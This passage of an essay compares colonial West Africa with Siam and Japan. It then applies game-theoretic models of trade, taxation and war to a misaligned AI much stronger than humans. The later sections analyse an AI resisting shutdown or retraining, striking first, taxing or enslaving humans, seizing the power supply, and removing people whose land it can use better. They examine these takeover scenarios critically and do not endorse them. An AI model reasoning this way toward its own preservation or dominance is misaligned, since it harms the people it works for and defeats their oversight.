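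The government hanged Riel and eight Native men that November. Most Cree and Blackfoot leaders had kept out of the fighting, but officials began requiring people to carry a pass when they left their reserves. No law authorised the passes, and the treaties had guaranteed the right to hunt across the land the nations had ceded.

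## Why West Africa was conquered and Siam and Japan were not, 1800 to 1900

The Cree, the Cherokees and the nawabs of Bengal all traded with Europeans for generations and then lost their land or their power to rule. Historians study these cases largely because they ended in conquest, so they can't show how often trade between unequal powers ends that way. Suppose trade came before conquest in fifty well-known cases. If only sixty weaker peoples ever traded with a much stronger power, then five in six of them lost their independence, but if five hundred did, one in ten lost it.

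This selection problem also distorts arguments about causes. A nearby European rival helps explain conquest only if such rivals were more common where conquest happened than where trade stayed peaceful. Someone who reads only about conquests may notice a rival nearby each time and blame the rivalry. To test that explanation, they also need to look at places that stronger powers could have conquered but didn't.

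West Africa, Siam (now Thailand) and Japan make a useful but imperfect comparison. Europeans traded on the West African coast for four centuries, then conquered nearly all of the region in about twenty years. In the nineteenth century, Siam and Japan signed treaties under threat and lost control of their tariffs, but kept their own governments.

### Four centuries on the coast

Portuguese ships began trading in West Africa in the fifteenth century, and the Dutch, English, French and Danes followed. By 1800 Europeans had dozens of forts there, most of them on the Gold Coast, in what is now Ghana. They paid rent to African rulers for the land under many of these forts, and few commanders had authority over anyone living beyond the range of their fort's guns.

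Disease was the most obvious obstacle to going further. According to Major Tulloch's army figures, reviewed in 1840 under the title *Statistical Reports on the Sickness, Mortality, and Invaliding among the Troops*, 483 per thousand white soldiers in Sierra Leone died each year, or about 350 after a correction for men who had died at the Gambia. At the Gambia itself, 108 men landed late in May 1825, just as the rains began, and 87 of them were dead by 21 September. The army sent 91 more. Sober living did not protect missionaries either. Of 89 who arrived on the coast between 1804 and 1825, 54 died there, according to another review of the *Statistical Reports*. *The White Man's Grave*, a study of how Britons saw the coast between 1780 and 1850, treats this mortality as the fact that any plan for the region had to start from.

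At Sierra Leone between 1819 and 1836, fever killed about 410 of every thousand white soldiers a year, but fewer than three of every thousand African soldiers. Disease therefore made it ruinous to conquer West Africa with European troops, but it would not have stopped a power that could pay for an African army, as the East India Company had paid for sepoys. No European power yet had enough revenue in West Africa to pay for one.

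The stronger African states could also defend themselves. Asante, which dominated the interior behind the Gold Coast, destroyed a British force in 1824 and killed the governor who led it. European merchants had been selling muskets to these states for generations, and European armies did not yet carry anything much better.

Africans also controlled the supply of what Europeans came to buy, which for most of this period was people. Europeans shipped about 12.5 million enslaved Africans across the Atlantic and bought most of them from African rulers and merchants. At its height, between 1760 and 1808, the slave trade made up more than nine-tenths of West Africa's exports by value. A buyer who attacked his suppliers would have had to seize captives himself, in country deadly to his soldiers, while his competitors went on buying a few miles down the coast. The long peace on the coast was therefore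 between partners in the slave trade and did not extend to the people they sold.

### Palm oil, quinine and the machine gun

Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807 and spent decades suppressing other countries' slave trades. Meanwhile, European factories needed palm oil to grease machines and make soap. Merchants also bought gum for textile makers and groundnuts for their oil. Frankema, Williamson and Woltjer (2018), in *An Economic Rationale for the West African Scramble*, assembled prices and quantities for more than fifty African products and found that in the 1830s West Africa's exports of these goods became worth more than its exports of slaves.

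A ruler needed soldiers to capture slaves, but a family with a few palm trees could make palm oil as efficiently as a large estate. The economic historian A. G. Hopkins argued that the shift from slaves to palm oil caused a "crisis of adaptation" for rulers who had lived off the slave trade. Later historians found that most of them adapted fairly well. In the eastern Niger delta, oil exports grew alongside slave exports before replacing them, and the same merchant families often ran both trades. Europeans still had to buy at the coast from African middlemen.

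Using force became easier over the same decades, though more slowly than the usual story suggests. French chemists had isolated quinine by the 1820s, but fever still wrecked a British expedition up the Niger in 1841. The surgeon, M'William, steered a ship back down the river while the expedition's geologist worked the engine, according to a review of the *Medical History of the Expedition to the Niger during the Years 1841-2*. *Inside Doctor Livingstone* describes how William Baikie used quinine on a later voyage, and how his journals convinced David Livingstone that it prevented malaria. Even in the late nineteenth century, white people in Lagos and Freetown died at a rate of 70 or 80 per thousand a year, according to *Colonialism, malaria, and the decolonization of global health*. In 1874, three men turned down the governorship of the Gold Coast before a fourth accepted it and died within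 the month.

European explorers had known how to use quinine for about thirty years before the conquest began in earnest, and steamers that could carry guns upriver were older still, so neither explains the timing by itself. New weapons fit the timing better. Breech-loading rifles spread through European armies in the 1860s and 1870s, and Hiram Maxim invented his machine gun in the mid-1880s. Most of the men who carried these weapons into the interior were African soldiers under European officers, which avoided the problem of disease more completely than quinine did. Frankema and colleagues observe that cheaper military force made the conquest feasible but did not make it desirable.

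### The king who struck out a clause

Jaja was born about 1821 and became a slave in the household of the king of Bonny, a trading state in the Niger delta. He rose to be one of Bonny's richest merchants and went to war with the king. During the long peace talks, he moved his followers to the mouth of the Imo river, on the route to the palm-oil country. In 1870, according to *Ja Ja of Opobo*, he declared his settlement independent and named it Opobo.

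*Removing Rulers in the Niger Delta, 1887–1897* uses British files to trace King Jaja of Opobo's dealings with the British. In 1873 the British signed a treaty that recognised him as king, barred Europeans from setting up trading posts in Opobo and closed the river to them above a certain point. This suited the British government, because protecting merchants upriver would have cost money. In 1884 a British consul, Edward Hewett, toured the delta with printed treaties of protection, mainly to keep out the French and Germans. He assured Jaja that the Queen had no wish "to take your country or your markets". Jaja signed, but only after striking out Article VI, which would have opened his territory to free trade.

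As the price of palm oil fell, the British firms at Opobo formed a cartel to stop paying commissions to African traders. Jaja broke the cartel by offering one of its members, Miller, Brother and Company, a large share of the trade. When the other firms tried to buy oil inland, he turned back their white agents, flogged their African ones, and had the inland people swear to deal only with him. The firms asked for a warship. In 1886 Hewett fined Jaja for breaking the treaty of 1873. The Foreign Office then realised that the treaty gave Jaja the right to do what Hewett was punishing him for, and announced that the treaty no longer applied.

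Lord Salisbury, who was both prime minister and foreign secretary, reviewed the papers in 1887, found no legal ground for acting against King Jaja, and ordered an inquiry. Harry Johnston, the young acting consul in the delta, had already telegraphed for permission to remove Jaja. Ten minutes before his message reached London, the Foreign Office had sent him one approving something else he had done, and Johnston took it as permission. On 19 September he invited Jaja to a meeting, promising that nobody would use force. When Jaja came, Johnston told him that he could go to Accra for trial or the British would crush him.

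The admiral who tried Jaja found no proof that he had closed the main inland market, but convicted him of obstructing a creek and of disloyalty to the treaty. By the admiral's own account, Jaja's men at the creek had merely been unfriendly. He found Jaja disloyal partly because Jaja had sent envoys to London without asking the consul. According to Hansard, the government told the Commons in March 1888 that the trial had been "thorough and patient". The admiral had reported that he could not take proper minutes because he found the witnesses' speech so peculiar. Salisbury privately thought the deportation indefensible "according to European notions of good faith", but the Foreign Office formally approved it in April 1888 so that nobody could sue. Jaja died on Tenerife in 1891, on his way home.

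By 1887 a telegraph cable linked the Niger Delta to London, so officials could settle in days a question that would have taken Clive a year. An agent on the spot still acted before London had decided, and the government kept what he gained, much as the East India Company's directors had kept Bengal.

The case also shows that the need for local labour can protect the labourers without protecting the middlemen who trade what they produce. The British could not have made palm oil without the farmers of the interior, and nobody proposed to remove them. Jaja was a middleman between the farmers and the ships, and the merchants believed they could do his job more cheaply themselves. Johnston also feared that Jaja might sell his country to France. Within ten years the British had removed two more rulers in the area, one of whom, Nana Olomu, had also refused the free-trade clause.

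### The Royal Niger Company

On the lower Niger, Britain left conquest to a chartered company. George Goldie merged the British firms on the river in 1879 and had bought out their French competitors by 1884. His agents collected treaties in which chiefs gave up "the whole of their territories". Few of the signatories can have understood that phrase as Goldie did. The British government wanted to keep France out of the region without paying for it, so in 1886 it gave his firm, soon known as the Royal Niger Company, a charter to govern these lands.

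The agreement Europeans made at Berlin in 1885 required the Company to allow free navigation. The Company complied, but charged licence fees and duties that hardly any outsider could afford. The merchants of Brass, at the river's mouth, now counted as outsiders, though they had bought oil along the lower Niger for generations. In January 1895 they attacked the Company's port at Akassa, and the Royal Navy retaliated by burning the capital of Brass. Two years later Goldie led about 500 African soldiers, with Maxim guns, against the cavalry of Nupe, a large Muslim state to the north, and beat an army many times the size of his own.

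The Royal Niger Company's charter lasted until the end of 1899. By then French troops were advancing from the west, and a trading firm could hardly fight France. The Company was neither defeated nor bankrupt when the British government paid it £865,000 and took over the territory it had secured.

### Rising prices or French rivals

Most of the conquest took place further north and west, under French officers, where the trade figures differ from those at Opobo. Frankema and colleagues measure West Africa's terms of trade, the price of its exports divided by the price of its imports. When the terms rise, the same barrel of oil buys more cloth. They find that the terms roughly doubled between 1835 and 1885, then fell, and by 1939 had lost all their gains since the early 1800s.

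Hopkins had argued nearly the opposite, using palm oil as evidence that prices turned against West Africa after the 1860s. In his account, African rulers then fought over shrinking revenues and raised tolls, and European merchants called for intervention. Frankema and colleagues agree that palm oil became cheaper relative to imports, but gum and groundnuts, which mattered more to the French, kept rising in price until the mid-1880s. Other historians have objected that the wars Hopkins had in mind, among the Yoruba in what is now Nigeria, had little to do with overseas trade.

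A boom in trade can encourage conquest even though it also makes peaceful trade more profitable. One reason is that the gains from ruling can grow while the cost of holding a place stays the same. Take again the power that gains 10 a year from trade and could raise 18 by ruling, at a cost of 9. Ruling would leave it with 9, so trade is better by 1. If a boom raises both gains by half, trade brings 15 and rule brings 27, but the garrison still costs 9, so rule is now better by 3. A slump can also lead to conquest if merchants think they can recover their losses by getting rid of the middleman, as seems to have happened at Opobo, so prices alone don't explain why conquest happens.

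In the 1880s West Africa supplied about 15% of France's imports from its colonial possessions, but only about 1% of Britain's, even excluding Canada and Australia. France also moved first. Its officials had discussed pushing inland from Senegal since the 1850s, but put the plan aside while France fought in Mexico and Indochina. They settled on a railway from Senegal to the Niger between 1876 and 1879, before Britain occupied Egypt in 1882. This timing weakens the case that the partition of West Africa began as a French response to events in Egypt.

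Anglo-French rivalry explains Britain's part much better than it explains France's. British ministers saw little to gain from governing the Niger, but they had a good deal to lose if France imposed high tariffs there. They acted in response to other powers, and sometimes too late, as when a German envoy reached the chiefs of Cameroon before the British consul, Hewett. France also wanted to recover its standing after losing to Prussia in 1871, and its officers hoped for promotion and believed wild stories about the gold of the interior. Frankema and colleagues claim only that trade made the expense of the scramble easier to defend in Paris, not that it caused the scramble, which seems about right. Exports from French West Africa fell sharply during the campaigns.

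In West Africa, France and Britain competed for land and then agreed on borders, whereas around the Great Lakes they had competed for Native allies. British treaties of protection barred African rulers from making agreements with other foreign powers without British consent, so these rulers could no longer play one power off against another. In 1890 the European powers also agreed to restrict the sale of modern guns across most of tropical Africa. Samori Touré, who fought the French in the upper Niger region until 1898, had his smiths copy French rifles by hand.

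### Villages with nothing to steal

South of the Congo forest, weaker peoples had found a way to trade safely with stronger ones without a treaty. Leeson (2007), in *Trading with Bandits*, reconstructs it from the reports of about twenty European travellers in what are now Angola, Zambia and the southern Congo. Caravans of African and Portuguese-speaking middlemen, typically 70 or 80 strong, came inland from the coast for ivory, beeswax and wild rubber. They had guns, which most villages lacked, and they could leave, while the villagers could not follow them or move away. Villagers would have gained little by refusing to trade with a caravan that had robbed them, since it could rob them again.

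The villagers could still choose how much to store. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a caravan can earn 10 by staying at home. If it visits a village with a full storehouse, it gains 20 by trading or 30 by plundering, so it plunders. If the village keeps only what it needs to live on, the caravan would gain only 4 by trading or 6 by plundering, so it stays at home. The village is then safe but poor, and no trade takes place.

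Credit solves this. The caravan hands over cloth and tobacco now and comes back later for ivory and rubber, which it can't steal now because nobody has collected them yet. If the goods will be worth 20, any caravan that values them today at more than 10 does better by paying in advance than by staying home. If the village fails to deliver, the caravan takes what little there is. One trader seized ten men and ten goats from a chief who could not pay his debt. (Leeson's model leaves out the work that villagers would save by defaulting, so it may overstate how reliable they were.) Credit also gave a trader reason to protect his debtors from other raiders while they gathered his rubber.

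The travellers' reports fit this fairly well. Traders complained that they had to give credit and then wait months or years. References to credit are rare in the first half of the century, when caravans mostly wanted slaves, and common in the second half, when they wanted rubber and ivory. A village could put off collecting rubber and ivory until it had been paid, but slaves and cattle were already there to steal. Where people and herds were the main wealth, headmen demanded a payment before they would allow any trading. Leeson sees this as a kind of insurance premium, paid by honest caravans, that helped cover the losses from caravans that stole. Headmen often asked for things they could consume before anyone came to steal them, such as an ox or alcohol.

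The region remained unsafe under this arrangement. Some caravans looted villages for food and slaves throughout the period. In the 1880s, Chokwe hunters who had acquired guns through the ivory and rubber trade sacked the capital of the Lunda empire.

Colonial governments ended the credit system from the 1890s onwards by forcing villagers to produce goods. In the Congo Free State, the private colony of King Leopold II of Belgium, soldiers held women hostage until the men of their village brought in a quota of rubber. The Portuguese conquered the Angolan interior over the next few decades and imposed taxes and forced labour. A visiting caravan could take only the goods already in a village, but a government with a permanent post nearby could also make the villagers keep working for it. Credit had protected villagers only while the stronger party could not force them to work. In *Some economics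 of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) turns Leeson's mechanism into a formal model of trade with AI.

### Informal control where possible

Europeans could get what they wanted from a place without ruling it. In *The Imperialism of Free Trade*, Gallagher and Robinson (1953) argued that historians who study only the formal colonies miss much of the British empire. By 1880, Britain had placed no more than a sixth of its foreign investment in its formal empire. Elsewhere it relied on commercial treaties, loans, friendly local politicians and occasionally a few warships. Gallagher and Robinson call this informal empire, and sum up British policy as "trade with informal control if possible; trade with rule when necessary".

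Gallagher and Robinson argue that Britain was as ambitious in the 1850s as in the 1890s, although it annexed much more in the later period. They explain the difference by whether informal methods still worked, which depended on how valuable a place was, how strong its government was, how willing its rulers were to cooperate, and whether European rivals left Britain alone there. In Argentina and Brazil, the people who profited from British trade came to run politics in favour of that trade, and Britain seldom needed to intervene. In tropical Africa, they think, Britain switched to formal rule because foreign competitors appeared and there were fewer large, strong states to work through.

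Historians have argued about the idea ever since. Attard writes in *Informal Empire* that the main dispute has been over whether to accept such a broad concept of empire. The theory also risks explaining too much, because it can treat any annexation as necessary and any lack of annexation as a sign that informal control was enough. The argument about weak African states is also doubtful in the case of Opobo, where Jaja kept order, paid his debts and delivered large amounts of oil. The British removed him because he was strong enough to keep their merchants out.

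Siam and Japan were still coerced, even though they were not conquered. Gallagher and Robinson's examples of informal control include the Japanese treaty of 1858 and the favours that Britain extracted from Siam.

### Siam between two empires

In 1688 Siam's army besieged a French garrison in Bangkok and made it leave. By the 1850s, driving out a European force was no longer realistic. Britain had beaten China in 1842 and taken neighboring Lower Burma in 1852. When Sir John Bowring arrived in 1855 to demand a treaty, King Mongkut negotiated one within weeks.

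The Bowring treaty limited Siam's import duty to 3%, let British merchants trade directly with anyone, and put British subjects under their own consul's courts (a privilege known as extraterritoriality). It also ended most royal trading monopolies, which had paid for much of the government. Mongkut was giving up the control over trade that Jaja would refuse to give up thirty years later. He then signed similar treaties with France, the United States and other countries so that no single power would dominate Siam. The crown made up much of the lost income by taxing opium, gambling and spirits, and rice exports grew more than tenfold by the early twentieth century.

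His son Chulalongkorn, who reigned from 1868 to 1910, rebuilt the state. He replaced hereditary provincial lords with salaried officials, hired foreign advisers from several countries, and began building railways and a modern army. But the army could not have stopped a European invasion. In July 1893 two French gunboats forced their way past the forts at the mouth of the Chao Phraya River and anchored at Bangkok. Siam appealed to Britain, which advised it to give in. Siam then handed over the Lao lands east of the Mekong.

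Siam's best protection was its location between British Burma and Malaya on one side and French Indochina on the other. Neither Britain nor France wanted to share a border along a rich river valley. In January 1896 they agreed that neither would send troops into the Chao Phraya basin without the other's consent. They did not consult Siam, and the agreement covered only the middle of the country. Siam had already given up its claim to most of Cambodia in 1867. It ceded more land to France in 1904 and 1907, and four Malay states to Britain in 1909.

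Siam's rulers made the kind of small, repeated concessions that keep the peace in Powell's model, and they stayed independent. This was partly because most of what they gave up was outlying territory that had paid them tribute but that they had never governed closely. Nobody asked the people who lived there whether they wanted to change rulers, and Siam's concessions hardly spared those people, including the Lao east of the Mekong, from conquest.

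### Japan closes the gap

The Dutch East India Company, which emptied the Banda Islands of their people in 1621, was later confined for a century and a half to a tiny artificial island in Nagasaki harbour. The shogun's government allowed it to trade on no other terms, and the company was too weak to resist. An American squadron under Matthew Perry ended Japan's near-seclusion by sailing into Edo Bay in 1853. In 1858 Japan signed treaties with the United States, Britain, France, Russia and the Netherlands that opened several ports, fixed its tariffs and exempted those countries' nationals from Japanese law.

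Some Japanese domains resisted. In 1863 British warships bombarded Kagoshima, the capital of Satsuma, after Satsuma retainers had killed a British merchant. In 1864 ships from four countries destroyed the coastal guns of Chōshū, which had been firing on foreign vessels. Both domains concluded that they needed the same weapons, bought them from foreign merchants, and in 1868 overthrew the shogun. The foreign powers declared neutrality in the civil war. A French minister had favoured the shogun, and British diplomats had good contacts among his enemies. France and Britain had once backed rival princes in southern India in much the same way, but in Japan neither sent an army.

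The new government abolished the domains in 1871. In 1873 it introduced conscription and a land tax payable in money, which gave it a national army and a way to pay for it. Japan's growing strength allowed it to end the unequal treaties with the Western powers. Britain agreed in 1894 to give up extraterritoriality, the foreign courts closed in 1899, and Japan gained full control of its tariffs in 1911. By then it had defeated China and Russia and taken Taiwan. It had also imposed an unequal treaty on Korea in 1876 and later annexed the country, treating it worse than the Western powers had treated Japan.

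### Which differences mattered

Reform alone does not explain why Siam and Japan escaped conquest and West Africa did not, because Burma also reformed and was conquered. King Mindon, who ruled what was left of Burma from 1853 to 1878, built factories, reformed taxes and signed commercial treaties with Britain. His successor looked for French support and fined a British timber company, and in November 1885 Britain conquered the kingdom in about two weeks. Reform probably did help Siam by depriving Europeans of pretexts, since its courts and officials became harder to describe as chaotic.

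Having several foreign partners probably mattered more, as long as they could not agree to divide the country. Britain and France each preferred a weak Siam between them to a shared border. In West Africa, they found it easier to divide the territory. Burma's king was still seeking French support against Britain when the British attacked, and his search gave them a reason to hurry.

Whether foreigners chose conquest also depended on how much they could get without ruling. Siam and Japan had central governments that could sign a treaty for the whole country and make their subjects keep it, so Europeans got low tariffs and open ports without paying for a garrison. Jaja could have given them the same terms at Opobo, but he refused. Japan, with more than 30 million people and a large warrior class, would also have been very expensive to hold.

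Three or four cases are too few to separate these causes. A proper count would start from trading relationships instead of wars. It would list every pair of stronger and weaker powers that traded in a given period, including those historians have neglected because nothing dramatic happened, and measure each power's strength as it was before the outcome. It would also need a rule for classifying countries like Siam, which lost provinces but kept its monarchy.

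It would also have to allow for time. Suppose fifty such relationships lasted 200 years each and forty ended in conquest. That is four in five, but only one conquest for every 250 years of trade. The cases are also not independent. A few decisions in Paris and London in the 1880s led to dozens of conquests in West Africa, so counting each as separate evidence would make the pattern look much firmer than it is.

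## Models in which a stronger AI would rather trade or tax than destroy

Humans have never dealt with AI systems much stronger than themselves, so writers have built models to predict how that would go. Several of these models imply that even a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with those of the people who made or use it, would often gain by leaving humans alive and productive. The models use the same theories of trade, war and taxation that help explain the colonial cases, so those cases are a reasonable test of their assumptions.

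### Many small bargains

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from current law, which treats an AI system as its maker's property. A company that owns a system with the wrong goals will want to shut it down or retrain it, because a better-behaved replacement would earn more. Either would stop the system from pursuing its goals, so it has a reason to resist, and governments would help the company overcome that resistance. The argument concerns AI of roughly human ability, broadly defined, because people could control a much weaker system and a much stronger one could defeat humanity whenever it chose.

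In their first game, each side either attacks, trying to disable the other for good, or leaves the other alone. The humans' payoff comes first in each cell:

| | AI attacks | AI holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **Humans hold back** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking yields 5000 instead of 3000 if the other side holds back, and 1000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks too. Both sides therefore attack and get 1000 each, although they would get 3000 each if both held back. A treaty would not help, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it.

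Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue. Humans and AIs could then make small bargains that courts can enforce, such as a vaccine design in return for computing time. In their second game, which models this trade, each bargain is worth 3 to each side. Either side can attack and collect 5,000, but that ends the trade for good. After 1,667 bargains each side has gained 5,001, more than it would have gained by attacking at the start.

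This result depends on the odd assumption that the 5000 is the attacker's total for the whole game, including anything it earned earlier. An AI that made 1,000 bargains and then attacked would score 5000, not 8000. Real conquerors keep their earlier profits, as the East India Company did when it took Bengal. If the AI kept its profits too, at every stage it would compare 5000 now with only the trade still to come. Salib and Goldstein assume that the trade has no fixed end, so their argument could still hold with this change, but only if future trade is worth enough today.

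### How much patience the result needs

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than present ones. They remark in a footnote that including it would generally just mean that cooperation needs more rounds to win. That is true only for very patient players. If a gain in the next round is worth d times the same gain now, then 3 a round for ever is worth

3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d)

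This exceeds 5000 only if d is greater than 0.9994. With d at 0.999, even endless trade is worth only 3000.

How demanding this is depends on how often the two sides trade. At 5% interest, a prize of 5000 is worth as much as 250 a year, or about 83 bargains at 3 each. Daily trade would easily be enough, but monthly trade would fall far short. Salib and Goldstein expect billions of bargains, which helps their case, but they say the payoffs are only illustrative. An AI would face much the same calculation as a colonial power choosing between trade and conquest.

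The chance that trade will end for some other reason has the same effect as impatience. An AI might not discount the future at all but still see a 1-in-1,000 chance each round that humans will soon have nothing it wants to buy. It should then value endless trade at 3000, and it should attack.

The humans must be patient too. Salib and Goldstein point out that a company that shuts down a misaligned AI gets the benefit, while the risk of retaliation falls on everyone. The East India Company's servants were in a similar position when they went to war with Mir Qasim. But the game treats humanity as a single player, so it cannot show how one company might start a conflict that most people would have given something up to avoid.

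### Trust, and the evidence that trade brings peace

Even when trade is worth more than an attack, a side that expects to be attacked does better to strike. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep to the plan. Salib and Goldstein think the gains from cooperation are large enough to make peace the natural choice, but they are not at 1,667 rounds, when trade is worth 5,001 and an AI should hold back only if it puts the chance of a human attack below about one in a thousand. If trade is worth 6,000, which takes 2,000 rounds without discounting, the AI should hold back as long as it thinks an attack is less likely than not. If trade is worth 10,000, it should hold back even if it thinks the chance of an attack is four in five.

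Much therefore depends on what each side believes about the other. Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, while AI systems are still weak. Humans could make a weak system work for them, so letting it bargain means giving something up, which makes their peaceful intentions more believable. Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems a right to improve or copy themselves, or broad rights to privacy, since these could upset the balance of power or hide a change in it.

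They also cite research on trade and peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. One survey of the research found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite.

Most of this evidence concerns groups under one government, which can punish rioters, or states with their own armies and allies. It may be a reasonable guide to an AI that humans could still fight on roughly even terms, but it is a much poorer guide to a stronger AI, for which Banda and Opobo are closer parallels.

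### Four positions of growing weakness

Thompson considers that harder case. His AI is far more capable than any human and gives human welfare no weight. It wants zinc to make paperclips, and humans own the zinc. Thompson then weakens the humans' position in stages.

At first a human government can still punish theft, but it will do so only if punishment costs less than the theft did. An AI that expects to be punished will buy the zinc instead of stealing it. Thompson accepts that some small thefts would go unpunished, as some crime does now. He doesn't consider an AI that splits one large theft into many, each too small to be worth punishing, which is roughly how Siam's rulers lost a good deal of territory.

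In the second setting, no government can punish the AI, but several equally strong AIs each have their own area. People can move some of their production to a rival's area if the local AI takes everything, so it may prefer to take only part of what they make. In the third setting, a single AI rules everywhere, so people cannot leave. If it takes everything, they have less reason to produce, and its later income falls. This is Olson's stationary bandit model with an AI as the bandit, and Thompson calls what it takes a tax.

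The same calculation covers both settings. Let S be what the AI gets in the first year by taking everything, s what it can take each year after that, and T what it would get each year by skimming or taxing. If d is again the value of next year's income relative to this year's, taxing for ever is worth T/(1 − d). Stealing is worth S now plus ds/(1 − d) later. Taxing is at least as good when

T/(1 − d) ≥ S + ds/(1 − d)

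Multiplying both sides by 1 − d and rearranging gives

d(S − s) ≥ S − T

The right-hand side is what the AI gives up this year by not taking everything. The left-hand side is the income it would lose next year if it did, discounted to this year's value. If S is 100, T is 30 and s is 5, taxing is better when d is at least 70/95, or about 0.74. An AI that values next year's income at three-quarters of this year's would therefore leave people enough to go on producing.

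Thompson expects a superintelligence to pass this test easily, because it can back itself up and never has to die. That is plausible for an AI that already rules everyone, but less so for one that expects its makers to replace it, which is the starting point of Salib and Goldstein's argument. If the chance of replacement is one in three each year, d is at most 0.67, however long the software could last. Short postings similarly lowered d for the East India Company's employees in Bengal.

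In these two middle settings the AI never trades, because paying for zinc always leaves it with less than skimming or taxing would. In Thompson's ranking, buying brings it even less than robbing people who have already lost everything. The taxpayers get nothing in return except the chance to keep producing. Thompson extends the argument to slavery, where a patient AI would feed, treat and even educate its slaves if that raised their output. These two settings therefore give an AI a reason to keep humans alive, but not to cooperate with them.

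Thompson suggests that the AI might gain by limiting itself, for example with a fixed tax schedule that encourages people to produce more. The East India Company's Permanent Settlement of 1793 was a limit of this kind, though Bengal's peasants gained little from it.

In the last setting, the AI can deal with the humans only once and has no interest in their future. The humans protect themselves as the villagers in Leeson's study did, by producing only what they need until someone pays in advance. Like Leeson's caravans, the AI will pay if the goods, discounted for the wait, are worth at least as much to it as its best alternative.

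By Thompson's own payoffs, people do better with a customer who pays in advance than with a ruler who taxes them, although he describes human welfare as falling at each stage. The danger is that the customer decides to stay and tax them, as the colonial governments did in the Congo and Angola.

### When the ruler can replace its subjects

Bengal after 1765 looks much like Thompson's third setting. The Company needed the peasants it taxed and did not want to get rid of them, even when it taxed them so heavily that it harmed its own interests.

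The Banda Islands do not fit Thompson's model, because his ranking of the payoffs rules out s being larger than T. Once the Dutch East India Company held the nutmeg trees, it expected to do better with planters and enslaved workers than with the Bandanese, so s was larger than T. If s rises from 5 to 40 in the example, taxing is better only when d is at least 70/60. Since d can't exceed 1, no ruler is patient enough to do better by taxing.

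Patience can even make things worse for the humans. Suppose that removing them brings no loot and costs the AI 100 in the first year, after which its own machines earn 40 a year from the same land. Taxing the humans would bring in 30 a year from the start. With d at 0.9, taxing is worth 300 and removal is worth 260, so the humans stay. With d at 0.95, taxing is worth 600 and removal is worth 660. The more patient AI removes them because it gives more weight to the extra 10 a year relative to the initial cost.

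Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI is impatient. But the company that ruined the nutmeg growers was planning far ahead, and patience protects people only while their ruler has no better use for what they live on.

Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from humans but harms them as a side effect, for example by polluting. He suggests that humans might pay it to stop, but it is hard to see what they could pay with if it needs nothing from them.

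### What human work is worth to an AI

Both models therefore need humans to have something to sell or be taxed on. They rely on comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain by hiring someone worse than you at a job if your time is worth more elsewhere. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant needs an hour but charges $300. Doing the return herself would cost the lawyer $500 in lost fees, so she hires the accountant.

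Salib and Goldstein then imagine an AI that cares only about finding prime numbers. It might have robots that maintain its servers better than people could, but the chips that control the robots could be looking for primes instead. If the AI is short of chips, it gains by paying people to maintain the servers. This gain may grow as the AI becomes more capable, since each hour of computing is then worth more to it.

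This works only if people do not use up what the AI is short of. People don't need advanced chips to live, but they do need energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They hope that a very capable AI would instead end the shortage, perhaps by developing fusion power.

Comparative advantage shows that two parties can both gain from trade while each keeps what it owns, but not that the stronger party gains more by trading than by taking what the weaker one owns. Suppose a town maintains an AI's servers, and the AI gains 250 a day from this after paying the town. If the AI could earn 400 a day from the town's land and electricity, it would gain more by taking them. Native hunters could still trap beaver more cheaply than anyone else when settlers began to want their trapping grounds.

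For now, AI depends heavily on human work. The Remote Labor Index, developed by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, from architecture to video animation, which took professionals a median of 11.5 hours each. Human reviewers judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the July results, puts the best agent's success rate at 16.1%, up from 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025.

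AI has taken over work inside AI companies even faster. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading meant that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it entirely on its own. To produce the estimate, Claude rated how far AI had automated about 15,000 tasks from the company's records.

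These figures cover work that people do on computers. An AI would also need power stations, mines and chip factories, where people may be useful for longer. Comparative advantage could keep people in work even after AI can do their jobs. So the figures show how quickly computer work can lose value, but not when all human work will become worthless to AI.

That speed affects Thompson's result. Suppose everything humans produce loses a quarter of its value to the AI each year, so that what the AI could later tax or steal shrinks at the same rate. An AI with a d of 0.95 would then decide as if d were 0.95 × 0.75, or about 0.71. That is just below the 0.74 it needs in the example, so it would take everything at once. It would do this as soon as it could foresee the decline, even if human work still had value.

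The fur trade south of the Great Lakes lost value in a similar way, and Americans began taking the hunters' land while the trade was still worth something. A partner whose work is losing value has the most bargaining power at the start, when a much stronger power may still be easy to get along with.

### A partner that keeps getting stronger

In Salib and Goldstein's game, an attack yields 5000 in every round. In practice, an AI's chances of winning would probably improve as it became more capable. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects this to cause the commitment problem that Fearon described between states. Humans would doubt that a stronger AI would keep a bargain it had made while weaker, so they would be tempted to shut it down early. The AI could foresee this and attack first.

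Goldstein gives three reasons to expect large shifts in power. AI systems improve fairly predictably as developers use more data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI can speed up the research that produces better AI. This last process appears to have begun, based on Anthropic's figures. Goldstein worries most about sudden abilities and faster research because, unlike gradual growth, they may not leave time for the concessions that keep the peace in Powell's model.

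Some of the things humans and AI might bargain over would themselves change the balance of power. An off-switch would give humans more power, and a right to self-improvement would give AI more. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, because even a limited right to self-improvement would shift some power to AI. The nawabs of Bengal faced the same difficulty with the fortified settlement at Calcutta.

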